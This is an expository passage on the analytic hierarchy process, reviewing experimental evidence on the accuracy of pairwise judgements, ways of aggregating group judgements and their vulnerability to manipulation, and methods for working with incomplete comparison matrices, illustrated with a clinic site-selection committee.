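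The third test compared the wealth of seven countries. The estimated shares were 0.429 for the United States and 0.231 for the Soviet Union, compared with 0.413 and 0.225 of the seven countries' combined national product in 1972. The estimate for China was the least accurate, at 0.021 compared with 0.043, although estimates of its national product at the time ranged from $74 billion to $128 billion. In the fourth test, people compared the weights of five objects, including a typewriter, a projector and a radio, by lifting them with the right hand. No estimate of an object's share of the total weight was off by more than 0.02.

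Part of this success comes simply from getting the order right. The centroid method, which Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, include among their comparisons, turns a bare ranking into weights. Among n items, the one in place i gets

(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)/n.

For six cities, this gives 0.408, 0.242, 0.158, 0.103, 0.061 and 0.028, which is already fairly close to the true shares. The next table compares the average error of Saaty's estimates with the error someone would make who knew the correct order and nothing else:

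| Test | Items | AHP | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 6 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Brightness, second group | 4 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Wealth | 7 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Weights | 5 | 0.012 | 0.027 |

The ratio judgements roughly halved the error in three of the tests and reduced it by much more for brightness. So people supplied real information about sizes, though less than the close match in the first table suggests.

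### How hard were the tests?

The evidence is thin. It consists of five matrices, one each for distances, wealth and weights and two for brightness, and Saaty chose the examples himself. The judges also knew some of the answers already, since anyone who flies regularly knows roughly how long it takes to reach London or Tokyo.

A less obvious problem is that Saaty had compared his scale with others on five applications, which included the distances, the brightness and the wealth of nations. A scale that does best in such a comparison is bound to look good on the examples used in it. Saaty also remarks that a good judge gets good results with any scale, and even by estimating the quantities directly.

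The items also suited the scale. The largest true ratio was about 9.7 for both brightness and wealth and roughly 10 for weights, so the scale let the judges express almost the whole range. Saaty assumes that judges scale their ratios so that the highest one corresponds to 9. This works well if the extremes differ about ninefold, but badly if they differ less, as with the distances of the cities around Naples.

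Two of the comparisons also checked the judgements against a slightly different quantity from the one judged. The question about wealth was how much more strongly one nation than another contributes its wealth to gain world influence, not how large its national product is. The judges of brightness reported how bright an object looked, whereas the inverse square law describes the light that reaches it. According to Stevens's power law, perceived brightness grows more slowly than the light does. With an exponent of 1/2, which is within the range Saaty mentions, the four shares should have been about 0.43, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.14.

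Some psychophysicists told Saaty that his results would have been worse at great distances for this reason, and he suggested that people had perhaps compensated for distance. Two errors may also have cancelled each other, if the judges' eyes compressed the ratios and the nine-point scale stretched them again.

Later studies used more people. In *A comparative study on precision of direct evaluations, the Pairwise Comparisons Method*, Cavallo and Ishizaka (2025) asked over 100 respondents to judge the areas of nine geometric figures and five distances between cities. Direct estimates were the least precise. Pairwise comparison was more precise, but it did not differ significantly from the Best-Worst Method, in which people compare every item only with the best and the worst. The experiment supports Saaty's claim that comparing well is easier than estimating well, but it does not show that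 people need to compare every pair.

Millet (1997), in *The effectiveness of alternative preference elicitation methods in the analytic hierarchy process*, tested the ways of entering judgements that AHP software offered at the time. From least to most accurate, they were:

1. direct estimates
2. adjusting several bars on a screen at once
3. adjusting bars for one pair at a time
4. comparing pairs in numbers
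5. comparing pairs in words

Words came first, which is surprising because the usual table for converting them to numbers exaggerates what people mean. But people who answer in numbers tend to understate large ratios, and for some sets of items a table that exaggerates will come closer to the truth. Millet used one simple problem, so the ranking could well be different for another.

He also found that the most accurate methods were not the easiest to use, and that users' impressions of accuracy differed substantially from actual accuracy. This finding matters more for a committee, because a member's feeling that the comparisons were right is little evidence that they were accurate.

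### Choosing chocolates

In *Does AHP help us make a choice?*, Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2010) wanted a test in which people had something to lose. They gave 21 students at the University of Exeter £15 each. Every student had to use the money to buy one of five boxes of chocolates at the shop price, between £3.29 and £9.99, and kept the change. Two students could not taste the chocolates for dietary reasons, which left 19 for the analysis.

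The experiment produced four rankings of the boxes for each student:

- **A:** the student's own ranking after tasting the chocolates
- **B:** the student's own ranking after making the AHP comparisons but before seeing the result
- **C:** the ranking that AHP calculated
- **D:** the student's final ranking after seeing C

To encourage honest answers all the way down the list, the researchers made only three randomly chosen boxes available. They then drew one of the rankings A, B and C at random and gave the student the available box that was highest in it. A student who would have got a different box under D could offer up to £1 to switch. This happened only once, and that student would not pay anything.

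AHP's ranking was usually close to the students' own. Each student ranked the boxes three times, and in 61 per cent of comparisons AHP's ranking was identical to the student's or differed only in the order of two adjacent boxes. A random ranking of five boxes would come that close about 4 per cent of the time. Twelve students put the same box first in all three of their rankings, and AHP also put it first for 11 of them. The rankings agreed this well even though only 31 per cent of the students had a consistency ratio of 0.1 or less. Inconsistent students changed their rankings no more often than consistent ones.

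However, the problem was fairly easy for AHP. Taste got an average weight of 0.43, more than twice the weight of value for money, and every student ranked it first or second among the five criteria. Ranking the boxes by taste alone might have given nearly the same result. Even so, for 12 of the 19 students, the three rankings they had made themselves were closer to one another than to AHP's, and the reverse was true for only two. Ishizaka and his colleagues conclude that it could be unwise to base the final decision on the AHP ranking alone.

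Huizingh and Vrolijk's students, who evaluated rooms to rent, had a harder problem because no single criterion dominated. AHP's top-ranked room was the student's favourite about half the time. A random pick would have matched the favourite for 25 per cent of students with four rooms and 4 per cent of those with 25. Huizingh and Vrolijk report rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.48, which means that AHP and the student put roughly three quarters of all pairs of rooms in the same order.

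AHP captures much, but far from all, of what people want. We can't tell from the mismatch whether AHP or the direct ratings are wrong, because the direct ratings may also contain mistakes, and AHP would be unnecessary if they were perfect.

### Do people adopt the answer because they have seen it?

The most interesting result of the chocolate experiment is that seeing AHP's ranking affected the direction in which the students' preferences changed, while making the comparisons apparently did not. Between A and B, while they were making the comparisons, two students moved mostly towards the ranking that AHP would later show them and two moved mostly away from it. Between B and D, after they had seen it, six moved towards it and none moved away.

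Ishizaka and his colleagues take this as evidence that AHP is useful, because it led people to reconsider. Some students wrote afterwards that it had reminded them to give certain criteria more weight, which is what a decision aid should do. But the students may also have deferred to a computer, or assumed that the experimenters wanted them to follow its advice. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show some students a ranking from another source, such as another student, and see whether they moved towards it too.

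The same thing happens with other methods. In a 1990 experiment on energy policy by Ralph Keeney and colleagues, which Ishizaka's team describes, 21 people first ranked the options informally and then did a formal analysis based on utility theory. When they were encouraged to resolve any differences between the two, 80 per cent changed their ranking and 67 per cent changed their first choice, mostly towards the formal result.

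Ishizaka and Siraj (2018), in *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, repeated the chocolate experiment with a £10 voucher for one of five campus coffee shops. They chose a problem without a dominant criterion, and each participant used one of three programs. One program used AHP. Another used SMART, in which people rate everything directly from 0 to 100. The third used MACBETH, in which people judge differences in attractiveness, and the program calculates results only once their answers are free of contradictions. With all three programs, participants who changed their ranking followed the program's recommendation.

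This makes it hard to count the changes as evidence for AHP in particular. Ishizaka and Siraj note that different methods often recommend different solutions to the same problem. If people move towards whichever recommendation they see, their later agreement with it does not show that it was right. A fairer test is to hide where each ranking came from, as Antoniades and Ishizaka did in their travel experiment.

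Satisfaction is an even weaker test. According to Ishizaka and his colleagues, Huizingh and Vrolijk (1997) found in *Extending the applicability of the analytic hierarchy process* that people choosing a room were more satisfied with AHP's result than with a random selection. Even a poor method should pass this test, because a random selection ignores everything the person has said. The comparison also doesn't show whether AHP satisfies people more than a simpler method would.

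### Five ways to weight the same criteria

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared AHP with four other ways of weighting criteria in an internet experiment with 407 participants, mostly students. Each participant named three jobs or careers relevant to their own situation and chose two to five criteria for judging them. They then weighted those criteria by all five methods in random order. For AHP, some participants used the usual whole numbers and others used the balanced scale.

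The table gives the average ratio between the weights of the most important criterion and the next one. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest averages among the groups of participants:

| Method | What the person does | First to second criterion | Dissatisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHP, whole numbers | Compares criteria in pairs | 3.76–3.93 | 2.56–2.67 |
| AHP, balanced scale | Compares criteria in pairs | 2.17–2.44 | 2.41–2.75 |
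| SMART | Gives the least important criterion 10 points and the others more | 1.46–1.83 | 2.52 |
| Direct weighting | Gives each criterion any number | 1.31–1.62 | 2.43 |
| Swing weighting | Gives the most valuable improvement 100 points and the others fewer | 1.23–1.45 | 2.54 |
| Trade-off | Adjusts one of two imaginary jobs until both are equally good | 1.36–1.56 | 2.76 |

With the usual AHP scale, people gave their most important criterion almost four times the weight of the next one. When the same people weighted the same criteria by direct weighting, swing weighting or trade-offs, the ratio was less than 1.5 overall. They were about equally satisfied with the results of all the methods, so satisfaction doesn't help us decide which ratio to believe.

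Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences to the numbers people choose from. In swing weighting, 62 per cent of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44 per cent did. A person who gives two criteria 100 and 80 points may add a third at 50, which raises the largest ratio from 1.25 to 2 merely because the list has another criterion. In AHP, the scale provides the numbers. Participants used the verbal labels about equally often on both AHP scales, although the balanced scale attaches much smaller numbers to them.

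If people had definite ratios in mind, they would have needed stronger words to express them on the balanced scale. Their answers did shift a little, with "very strongly" and above making up 31 per cent instead of 22, but not nearly enough to compensate for the difference in scale. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen mention the possibility that the numbers describe only the rank of the criteria.

The agreement among direct weighting, swing weighting and trade-offs is some evidence for the smaller ratios. The trade-off method is the most informative of the three because it derives the weights from jobs that people call equally good, without requiring them to judge importance. But its questions were difficult, and about one participant in eleven gave answers that implied a weight of zero for some criterion. The calculation also assumed that every step on a criterion was worth the same. The three methods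 could also agree because people prefer similar round numbers in all of them.

The experiment also casts doubt on one piece of advice given to the clinic committee. Participants who saw the best and worst levels of each criterion next to the AHP questions gave much the same weights as those who did not. All of them had already dealt with these ranges in other parts of the experiment, so both groups may have had them equally in mind. People may also have ignored the ranges even when they were on the screen. The committee should therefore check that its members use the prices and journey times, for example by asking what each answer implies in dollars per minute.

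The effect of the weights depends on the decision. All five methods put the same job first for 69 per cent of participants and ranked all three jobs the same way for 56 per cent. AHP with whole numbers agreed with each of the other methods on the first choice for 75 to 82 per cent of participants, and the balanced scale raised this to 82 to 89 per cent. The centroid method, which uses only the order of the criteria, agreed with each of the other four for 76 to 78 per cent. By this measure, ratio judgements on the usual scale added hardly anything beyond the order of the criteria.

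### From distances to importance

The tests with physical quantities support some parts of AHP. People who know something about a set of items can usually order them and roughly estimate their relative sizes, and a full set of comparisons averages out many of their mistakes. There is no obvious reason for this averaging to stop working when the items are criteria, as long as a person's errors do not all go in the same direction.

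The sizes of the officer's ratios, however, can't be checked the way distances can. A map can show that Tokyo is 1.3 times as far from Philadelphia as Cairo is, not 3 times, but if the officer says that cost is 3 times as important as access, nothing comparable can show that the right figure is 1.4. Saaty expected power-law distortions to disappear when judges rely on knowledge instead of their senses, but most of the students who compared distances from Milan still understated large ratios, even though they were relying on knowledge. They had also learned from years of maps and journeys, whereas the officer has probably never had any feedback on a judgement of importance.

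It is also unclear whether the widest gap among the officer's criteria is close to ninefold, as it was in three of Saaty's examples. If the true weights are close together, the nine-point scale will spread them too far apart. Each of Saaty's four physical examples also concerns a single property, so none of them tests whether people can carry out the last step of the method, which is to weight several properties against one another and add up the results.

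If the clinic committee keeps only the officer's ranking of the criteria and applies the centroid method, cost gets a weight of 0.611, access 0.278 and room to expand 0.111. With the officer's judgements of the sites unchanged, X then beats Y by 0.509 to 0.491. With the officer's ratios, Y beat X by the same scores. Y's narrow lead therefore depends on how many times more important the officer considers cost than the other criteria, and tests with distances or physical weights cannot confirm that number.

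## Does using a group make the judgements more reliable?

Nobody can look up the right ratio of cost to access, but an average of the three clinic committee members' answers may be better than a single answer. Whether it is depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Suppose the members all have a ratio of 3 in mind. If some carelessly answer 2 and others 5, the geometric mean of many answers will be close to 3. If everyone tends to answer 2, the mean will be about 2 however many people the committee asks.

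### What averaging removes and what it leaves

If the members' random errors are independent and equally large, the error of the merged judgement on the logarithmic scale follows a simple formula:

average squared error = b² + σ²/k

Here σ is the size of one member's random error, k is the number of members and b is the bias they share. The table assumes that each member's random error is typically a factor of 1.8, about what the Budapest students' inconsistency about summer houses implies. The shared bias is a factor of 1.4, as when people with a ratio of 7 in mind report 5:

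| Members | Typical error without bias | Typical error with shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 1.41 |

A hundred people would get within about 6 per cent of the right ratio if they had no bias, but with the bias they would still miss it by a factor of 1.4. Adding ninety members to a group of ten would reduce the error only from a factor of 1.47 to 1.4, while halving the group's bias would reduce it to 1.28.

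Published margins of error can leave out shared bias. *R&D evaluation methodology based on group-AHP with uncertainty* (2021) gives a formula for the error in a group's weights that has the number of experts in the denominator, so the error shrinks as the group grows. But the formula assumes that the experts' errors average zero on the logarithmic scale, which rules out a shared bias. Such a bias can come from shared information as well as from a distorted sense of ratios. If all three committee members have read the same misleading estimate of land prices, their errors will point the same way.

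Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2014), in *Empirical properties of group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, developed a method for separating random errors in a comparison matrix from errors due to the cognitive distortions that mathematical psychology predicts. When they tested it on experimental data, the distortions affected the group results more than the random errors did.

Their earlier study of distances from Milan helps explain why. Most of the students erred in the same direction, so merging their answers would cancel little of the distortion. Suppose every judge reports a ratio of 9 as 5.3, apart from random error. The merged answer of a hundred such judges will be very near 5.3, and their close agreement may make it look trustworthy.

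Averaging the judgements differently is unlikely to solve this. Bernasconi and colleagues identify five main classes of aggregation methods that give identical or very similar expressions for the group's priorities. They propose correcting the systematic distortions instead.

### How merging hides contradictions

Suppose one member judges A to be 3 times as good as B, B to be 3 times as good as C, and A and C to be equally good. Another judges A to be 1/3 as good as B, B to be 1/3 as good as C, and A and C to be equally good. Each matrix has a consistency ratio (CR) of about 0.48, almost five times the usual limit. But the geometric mean of 3 and 1/3 is 1, so the merged matrix contains only ones. Its CR is zero, and the group appears perfectly consistent in judging the three items equally good.

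This happens because the two members contradict themselves in opposite directions. Both members judged A and C equally good, but the first member's other judgements imply that A is 9 times as good as C, and the second member's imply that it is 1/9 as good. Merging the judgements also takes the geometric mean of these discrepancies, which is 1, so the merged judgements show no contradiction.

Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2018), in *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions*, show that the same can happen with any inconsistent matrix. If a second member gives the reciprocal of every judgement, the merged matrix is all ones. In their example, one member prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, each by a factor of 9, and the other reverses all three preferences by the same factor. The inconsistency of a merged matrix can therefore be zero, however badly the members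 contradict themselves.

There is an upper bound for some indices. The consistency index of the merged matrix is never greater than the weighted average of the members' indices. If every member has a CR below 0.1, the merged matrix does too. Koczkodaj's index, which looks for the worst contradiction, has a weaker bound, since the merged value cannot exceed that of the least consistent member but can exceed the average. Brunelli and Fedrizzi merge the first circular matrix with a perfectly consistent one:

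| | Consistency index | Koczkodaj's index |
|---|---|---|
| Circular member | 3.56 | 0.999 |
| Consistent member | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| Merged matrix | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Of the nine indices they examine, four have no such bound, so a group can look less consistent than any of its members.

Xu published a proof for Saaty's index in 2000, but Lin and colleagues found it unsatisfactory in 2008. Liu and colleagues supplied a valid one in 2012. It then turned out that Elsner and colleagues had solved a more general problem in 1988.

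Averaging the members' judgements also reduces contradictions that are random. Twice the consistency index is roughly the variance of the errors, and averaging k independent answers divides that variance by k. Ten members who each have a CR of 0.3 can therefore expect a merged CR of about 0.03, although none of them would pass the consistency test alone. The merged judgements contain less random error than any one member's, but the low CR doesn't show whether the members understood the questions. It would be almost as low if they all understated large ratios. Brunelli and Fedrizzi advise against using a merged matrix's inconsistency to measure the members' inconsistency.

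### When the average describes nobody

Averaging makes an estimate more reliable if the members are estimating the same thing. If half a group judges cost to be 9 times as important as access and the other half judges it 1/9 as important, the merged judgement is 1, meaning equal importance, which no member believes. Adding more members of both kinds would make the merged judgement very stable, but it would not describe the group any more accurately.

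A committee can detect such cases by measuring how widely the answers to each question vary. One way is to take the standard deviation of the answers' logarithms and convert it back into a factor. The clinic committee's answers about the sites have spreads of only 1.4 to 1.5, but those about the criteria have spreads of 3.5 for cost against access, 4.0 for cost against room to expand, and 4.9 for access against room to expand.

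One can judge whether a spread is large by comparing it with what random error alone would produce. If three people had the same ratio in mind and their errors were normally distributed on the logarithmic scale with a typical factor of 1.8, their answers would have a spread of 3.5 or more in only about one committee in ninety, but a spread of 1.5 or more in over half of them. So the members may well see the sites the same way, but they almost certainly disagree about the criteria. With only three people, the result depends heavily on the assumed factor of 1.8, but the gap between the two sets of spreads is wide.

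In a large group, one can look for camps. Ágoston, Bozóki and Csató (2024), in *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices*, do this as follows:

1. They compute the distance between every two members' matrices, for example as the square root of the summed squared differences between the logarithms of the judgements.
2. They decide how many clusters to look for.
3. A program picks that many members' matrices as centres, so that the total distance from every matrix to its nearest centre is as small as possible.

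Each centre is a matrix that somebody filled in, so the members may find it easier to accept than an average that resembles nobody's opinion. One can also require the centres to have a low CR.

Ágoston and colleagues applied this to the Budapest experiment. The 66 students who compared four countries on a map split into clusters of 47 and 19, and two measures of distance gave the same split. The central student of the larger cluster judged the biggest country to be 6.5 times the size of the smallest, while the central student of the smaller cluster judged it to be 5 times. The true ratio was 5.99. The clusters did not simply separate consistent students from inconsistent ones.

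The 82 students who compared eight countries fell into two clusters, one with 81 members and the other with one. The lone student had entered 0.1 for a pair where the centre of the large cluster was 10.1, evidently by reversing the ratio. Averaging all 82 students' judgements would have hidden this mistake.

However, the most central member isn't always a good representative, because someone whose individual answers are close to the others' can still reach a different conclusion. Across all six of the clinic committee's answers, the distance is 3.0 between the officer and the doctor, 3.5 between the officer and the planner, and 4.1 between the doctor and the planner. The officer is closest to the others overall, so with a single cluster the officer's answers would represent the whole committee. Site Y would then win, although only the officer prefers it.

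### Bringing the members closer together

A committee can also show its members the group's result and ask them to reconsider. *A study on the anonymity of pairwise comparisons in group decision making* (Brunelli, 2019) describes the Delphi method, in which members answer a questionnaire anonymously. A discussion leader shows them the combined answers, and after discussing these they may revise their own in the next round. The process ends when the members agree closely enough or have completed a set maximum number of rounds.

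This helps if someone has misread a question or lacks a fact that another member knows. But closer agreement is not in itself evidence of better judgements. Suppose the officer, the doctor and the planner, who answered 3, 1/4 and 1 for cost against access, all move halfway towards the merged answer of 0.909 on the logarithmic scale, to 1.65, 0.48 and 0.95. The committee now looks much more united, because the spread has fallen from 3.5 to 1.9, but the merged answer is still 0.909.

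Distance-based aggregation keeps the members' answers unchanged but, instead of averaging their priorities, finds the set of priorities with the smallest total distance from them. Szádoczki and Duleba (2022), in *Distance-based aggregation in group AHP*, compared two versions with the usual averages of individual priorities in 88,000 simulated cases. One uses straight-line distance, and the other uses Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of ratios. Both did significantly better than the averages when there were at most six items, and the straight-line version did better for every number of items normally used in AHP. According to Ágoston and colleagues, Duleba and Szádoczki (2022), in *Comparing aggregation methods in large-scale group AHP*, also found an advantage for large groups.

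Szádoczki and Duleba judged which method was "better" using Kendall's W, a statistic that measures how closely the group's ranking agrees with the members' rankings. Suppose five members compare sites X and Y, with scores that sum to 1. Three members give X a score of 0.55 and the other two give it 0.10. The arithmetic mean for X is 0.37, so Y wins. The score with the smallest total distance from the members' scores is 0.55, so X wins, which matches three members' rankings instead of two.

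A group that wants to follow its majority may prefer the second result. But if the two dissenters have read a survey that the others missed, the mean may be closer to the truth, even though it would score lower on rank agreement. The simulations therefore show that distance-based methods represent the members' rankings well, but not whether they make the judgements more accurate.

### Members who misreport

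The discussion so far has assumed that members are honest, if sometimes mistaken. But a member who cares only about the outcome can exaggerate. If one member changes a judgement from 1 to 9, the merged judgement is multiplied by the kth root of 9, where k is the number of members. This is 2.08 in a group of three and 1.25 in a group of ten. A change from 1/9 to 9 multiplies the merged judgement by 4.33 in the group of three and by 1.55 in the group of ten.

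In the clinic committee, merging the honest judgements gives X a score of 0.603. Suppose the officer wants Y and answers strategically:

| Judgement | Honest answer | Strategic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost against access | 3 | 9 |
| Cost against room to expand | 5 | 9 |
| Access against room to expand | 2 | 1 |
| X against Y on cost | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| X against Y on access | 4 | 1 |
| X against Y on room to expand | 3 | 3 |

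X's score falls to 0.499, and Y wins. The consistency check does not detect this, because the strategic answers about the criteria are perfectly consistent (a CR of 0, compared with 0.003 for the honest answers) and a single comparison of two sites cannot be inconsistent.

In *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method*, Strada and Kułakowski (2022) distinguish manipulation by the organiser from manipulation by the experts. The organiser can add or remove criteria, drop comparisons, change the order of the questions or choose which experts to invite. The experts can give false answers, perhaps for a bribe. In their model, the briber pays for each changed judgement and must keep the matrix consistent enough to be accepted.

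One of their algorithms shows how little the second condition protects a group. Suppose an honest expert would rate A, B and C in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and the briber wants B to beat A. The expert first changes B against A from 1/2 to 1.2, which does not quite put B ahead. Since A is rated 4 times as good as C, the expert then changes B against C from 2 to 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. The ratings are now 4 : 4.8 : 1, so B leads, and the matrix is as consistent as before. With n alternatives, the algorithm changes at most n − 1 judgements and stops as soon as the favoured alternative is ahead. Their algorithms do not always succeed, but a dishonest expert can clearly pass a consistency check.

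Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues (2023), in *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*, simulated bribery in 4,000 cases, each with 20 experts comparing five to seven alternatives. The experts in each case started from the same true priorities, which the program disturbed at random. A briber then approached the strongest supporters of the leading alternative, one after another, until the runner-up won. Each bribed expert rated the runner-up 9 times as good as every other alternative and the leader 1/9 as good. One to three bribes were usually enough, and the attack eventually worked in every case.

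They tested three defences. The first compares each expert's priorities with the group's and gives the closest expert a weight of 5, the furthest a weight of 1 and the others something in between. The second gives less weight to inconsistent experts, and the third combines the two. The table shows the results for groups with an average consistency index of at most 0.1. The last column shows how often a defence changed the ranking when nobody had cheated:

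| Experts get more weight for | Original winner restored | Honest ranking changed |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the group | 89% | 8% |
| Consistency | 85% | 6% |
| Both | 88% | 5% |

These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the simulated cheats were crude. They rated the runner-up 9 times as good as a third alternative, and that alternative 9 times as good as the leader. This implies that the runner-up is 81 times as good as the leader, but they entered 9. An expert who lied in the way Strada and Kułakowski describe would be hard to catch by looking for inconsistency. Kułakowski and colleagues expect such lying to be difficult when there are many alternatives, little time and a random order of questions, which seems plausible. That difficulty would not have hindered the clinic's officer, who had only six questions to answer.

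The simulation also contained no real disagreement, because the honest experts differed only by random error. An opinion far from the others was therefore bound to be a bad one. On a real committee, such an opinion may come from a liar, from someone who made a mistake, or from the only person who knows the subject. If the clinic committee used the first defence on its members' final scores, the planner would get a weight of 5, the doctor 2.5 and the officer 1. The officer's share of the total weight would fall from a third to about 12 per cent, even though the officer had answered honestly.

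The rule always gives the furthest member a fifth of the closest member's weight, even when they barely differ. Members who learn about the rule also have a reason to report what they expect the others to say. It is safer to use the same calculations to find out whose answers are unusual, and to ask for the reasons before changing any weights.

Kułakowski and colleagues cite a game-theoretic analysis by Sasaki, which found that giving truthful comparisons is a dominant strategy in very few situations. A dominant strategy is one that serves a participant's own interests best whatever the others do.

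### Anonymity and dominant members

People may also misreport because they are afraid to disagree with a superior. Anonymity can reduce that pressure, but in a small group the answers may not stay secret. Brunelli shows how members can work out one another's judgements from their own answers and the merged matrix. In a group of two, they can do so exactly. If one member said 4 and the merged judgement is 2, the other must have said 1, because the geometric mean of 4 and 1 is 2.

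In larger groups, members can only narrow down what the others answered. The officer said 3 for cost against access, and the merged judgement is 0.909, so the doctor's and planner's answers must multiply to 0.909³/3, or 0.25. The lowest possible answer is 1/9, so neither answer can be above 2.25. The officer therefore knows that neither colleague considers cost more than about twice as important as access. In one of Brunelli's examples, with four members, one member can tell that another rated the first item at least 6 times as important as the last.

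He measured how much members could infer in 1,000 randomly generated groups of each size from three to ten. With more than seven members, they could rarely learn much, and using a shorter scale made little difference. But real opinions are less varied than random ones, and if the merged judgement is 9, everyone must have answered 9, whatever the size of the group. A small committee that wants secrecy should therefore be careful about publishing its merged judgements. Secrecy also makes strategic answers harder to challenge, however.

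von Solms and Peniwati (2001), in *An Empirical Comparison of Two Choice Aggregation Methods*, tested a procedure meant to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting the power of dominant members. They divided 30 volunteers into seven groups of four or five. One group had members of equal rank, and each of the others included somebody who outranked the rest by one to five levels of management. The groups compared the areas of seven geometric figures and the importance of seven criteria for judging how serious a safety, health or environmental incident is. Every comparison went through three rounds:

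1. The members answered privately.
2. They discussed their answers and agreed on a number for the group.
3. They answered privately again, with both earlier answers in front of them.

Most members moved towards the group's answer, but many stayed some distance from it. For the areas, 66 per cent closed less than half of the gap between their first answer and the group's, and only 7 per cent closed more than three quarters of it. For the importance of the incident criteria, 47 per cent closed less than half and 30 per cent closed more than three quarters. Members gave way more readily on importance than on areas, and many said in interviews that they had felt unsure about the criteria. This is a concern for AHP committees, which mostly judge importance, because some members may converge simply because they are uncertain.

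Some members who said they felt strongly dominated adopted the group's answer almost completely, while others hardly moved towards it. On average, those who felt more dominated conformed more, though von Solms and Peniwati call the evidence unconvincing. Several participants said they valued the last round because it let them express their own view whatever the dominant member thought.

The areas had known true values, so von Solms and Peniwati could also compare the accuracy of the three rounds. They used an index of the distance between the estimated and true shares, where lower is better:

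| Result | Average index |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of private answers before discussion | 3.30 |
| Answer agreed in discussion | 3.33 |
| Geometric mean of private answers after discussion | 3.80 |

The differences are not statistically significant, and seven groups are too few to detect anything but a large effect. All three averages were above 2.75, the study's limit for a good match. The private answers before discussion were closer to the truth than the agreed answer in four groups, about equally close in one and further in two. Discussion therefore brought the members' judgements closer together without any visible gain in accuracy, on a task where they could all see the figures.

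## Can the method work with fewer or less precise judgements?

The clinic committee had only six questions to answer, but with seven criteria each member would have 21 about the criteria alone. In *Fewer Comparisons*, Wedley (2009) found that people took an average of 17 minutes to make 28 comparisons of how far eight cities are from Singapore. He notes that AHP users often complain of losing attention. Members may also be unable to say whether cost is 4 or 5 times as important as room to expand. A committee may therefore want to ask fewer questions, accept vaguer answers, or both.

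### The smallest set of judgements

For n items, n − 1 judgements are enough to fix all the priorities if they link all the items. With four items, comparing A with B, B with C and C with D is enough, because multiplying along the chain gives every other ratio. Comparing A with B, B with C and A with C also takes three judgements but leaves D out. A set of comparisons that links every item without forming a loop is called a spanning tree.

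Without a loop, no answer can contradict another. The finance officer answered 3 for cost against access, 5 for cost against room to expand and 2 for access against room to expand. If the officer had skipped any one of these questions, the other two answers would have been perfectly consistent, with a consistency ratio (CR) of zero. But site X would have won without the first answer, and site Y without the second or the third.

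### Calculating with gaps

Most proposals therefore use more than n − 1 judgements but fewer than the full set. Suppose someone judges A to be twice as good as B, B twice as good as C, C twice as good as D, and A 4 times as good as D, but does not compare A with C or B with D. The first three judgements imply that A is 8 times as good as D, so the fourth contradicts them.

Logarithmic least squares, the method behind the row geometric mean, still works here. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors on the logarithmic scale, but counts only the pairs that the person compared. This gives one linear equation per item. For A, which the person compared with B and D, it is

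2 log w_A − log w_B − log w_D = log 2 + log 4.

The four equations, together with the rule that the weights sum to 1, give 0.463, 0.275, 0.164 and 0.097. These weights spread the discrepancy of 8 against 4 evenly around the loop, so each 2 becomes 1.68 and the 4 becomes 4.76.

Patrick Harker adapted the eigenvector method in 1987. He fills each gap with the unknown ratio of the two weights, wᵢ/wⱼ. In row i of the eigenvector calculation, that entry is multiplied by wⱼ, which leaves just wᵢ. One can therefore put a zero in the gap and add 1 to the diagonal entry of the row instead:

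| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **B** | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| **D** | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

The principal eigenvector of this matrix gives the same four weights. The two methods agree here because the judgements form a single loop, but they can differ when there are several loops.

Another way to fill the gaps is to use every spanning tree. Leaving out one of the four judgements at a time gives four trees, which give ratios of A to D of 8, 4, 4 and 4. The geometric mean of these is 4.76, the same as before. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) proves that the geometric mean of the weights from all spanning trees always equals the least-squares weights. Solving the equations is usually much faster, since a complete matrix of seven items has 16,807 trees.

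### Which pairs to compare

If two items are linked only through a long chain of other comparisons, the estimate of their ratio accumulates the errors of every comparison in the chain. Bozóki, Szádoczki and Tekile (2020), in *Filling in pattern designs for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, mention a ranking of table tennis players that appeared misleading because two players were connected only through a long series of matches. They look for patterns in which every item appears in equally many comparisons, or nearly so, and the longest chain is as short as possible.

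For ten items, the best pattern with three comparisons per item takes 15 judgements instead of 45. Five items form a ring, and each is compared with its neighbours. The other five form a second ring, and each is compared with the items two places away. Each item in the first ring is also compared with its counterpart in the second. Any two items not compared directly have then both been compared with the same third item. Such patterns can be hard to find by trial. For 15 items with four comparisons each, there are 805,491 connected patterns, and only one links every pair either directly or through one other item.

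The next table shows how much the pattern matters for ten items. It assumes independent random errors of a factor of 1.8 in each judgement, as in the earlier estimates for groups, and weights computed by logarithmic least squares. The last two columns give the typical error in the ratio of two items, first over all pairs and then for the worst pair:

| Pattern | Judgements | All pairs | Worst pair |
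|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each item with the next | 9 | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| Star: one item with all the others | 9 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Ring: a chain with its ends joined | 10 | 2.22 | 2.53 |
| Three comparisons per item, as above | 15 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Every pair | 45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

A star is far better than a chain with the same number of judgements. Going from 9 judgements to 15 removes much of the error. The remaining 30 help less, but they still matter when two alternatives are close together.

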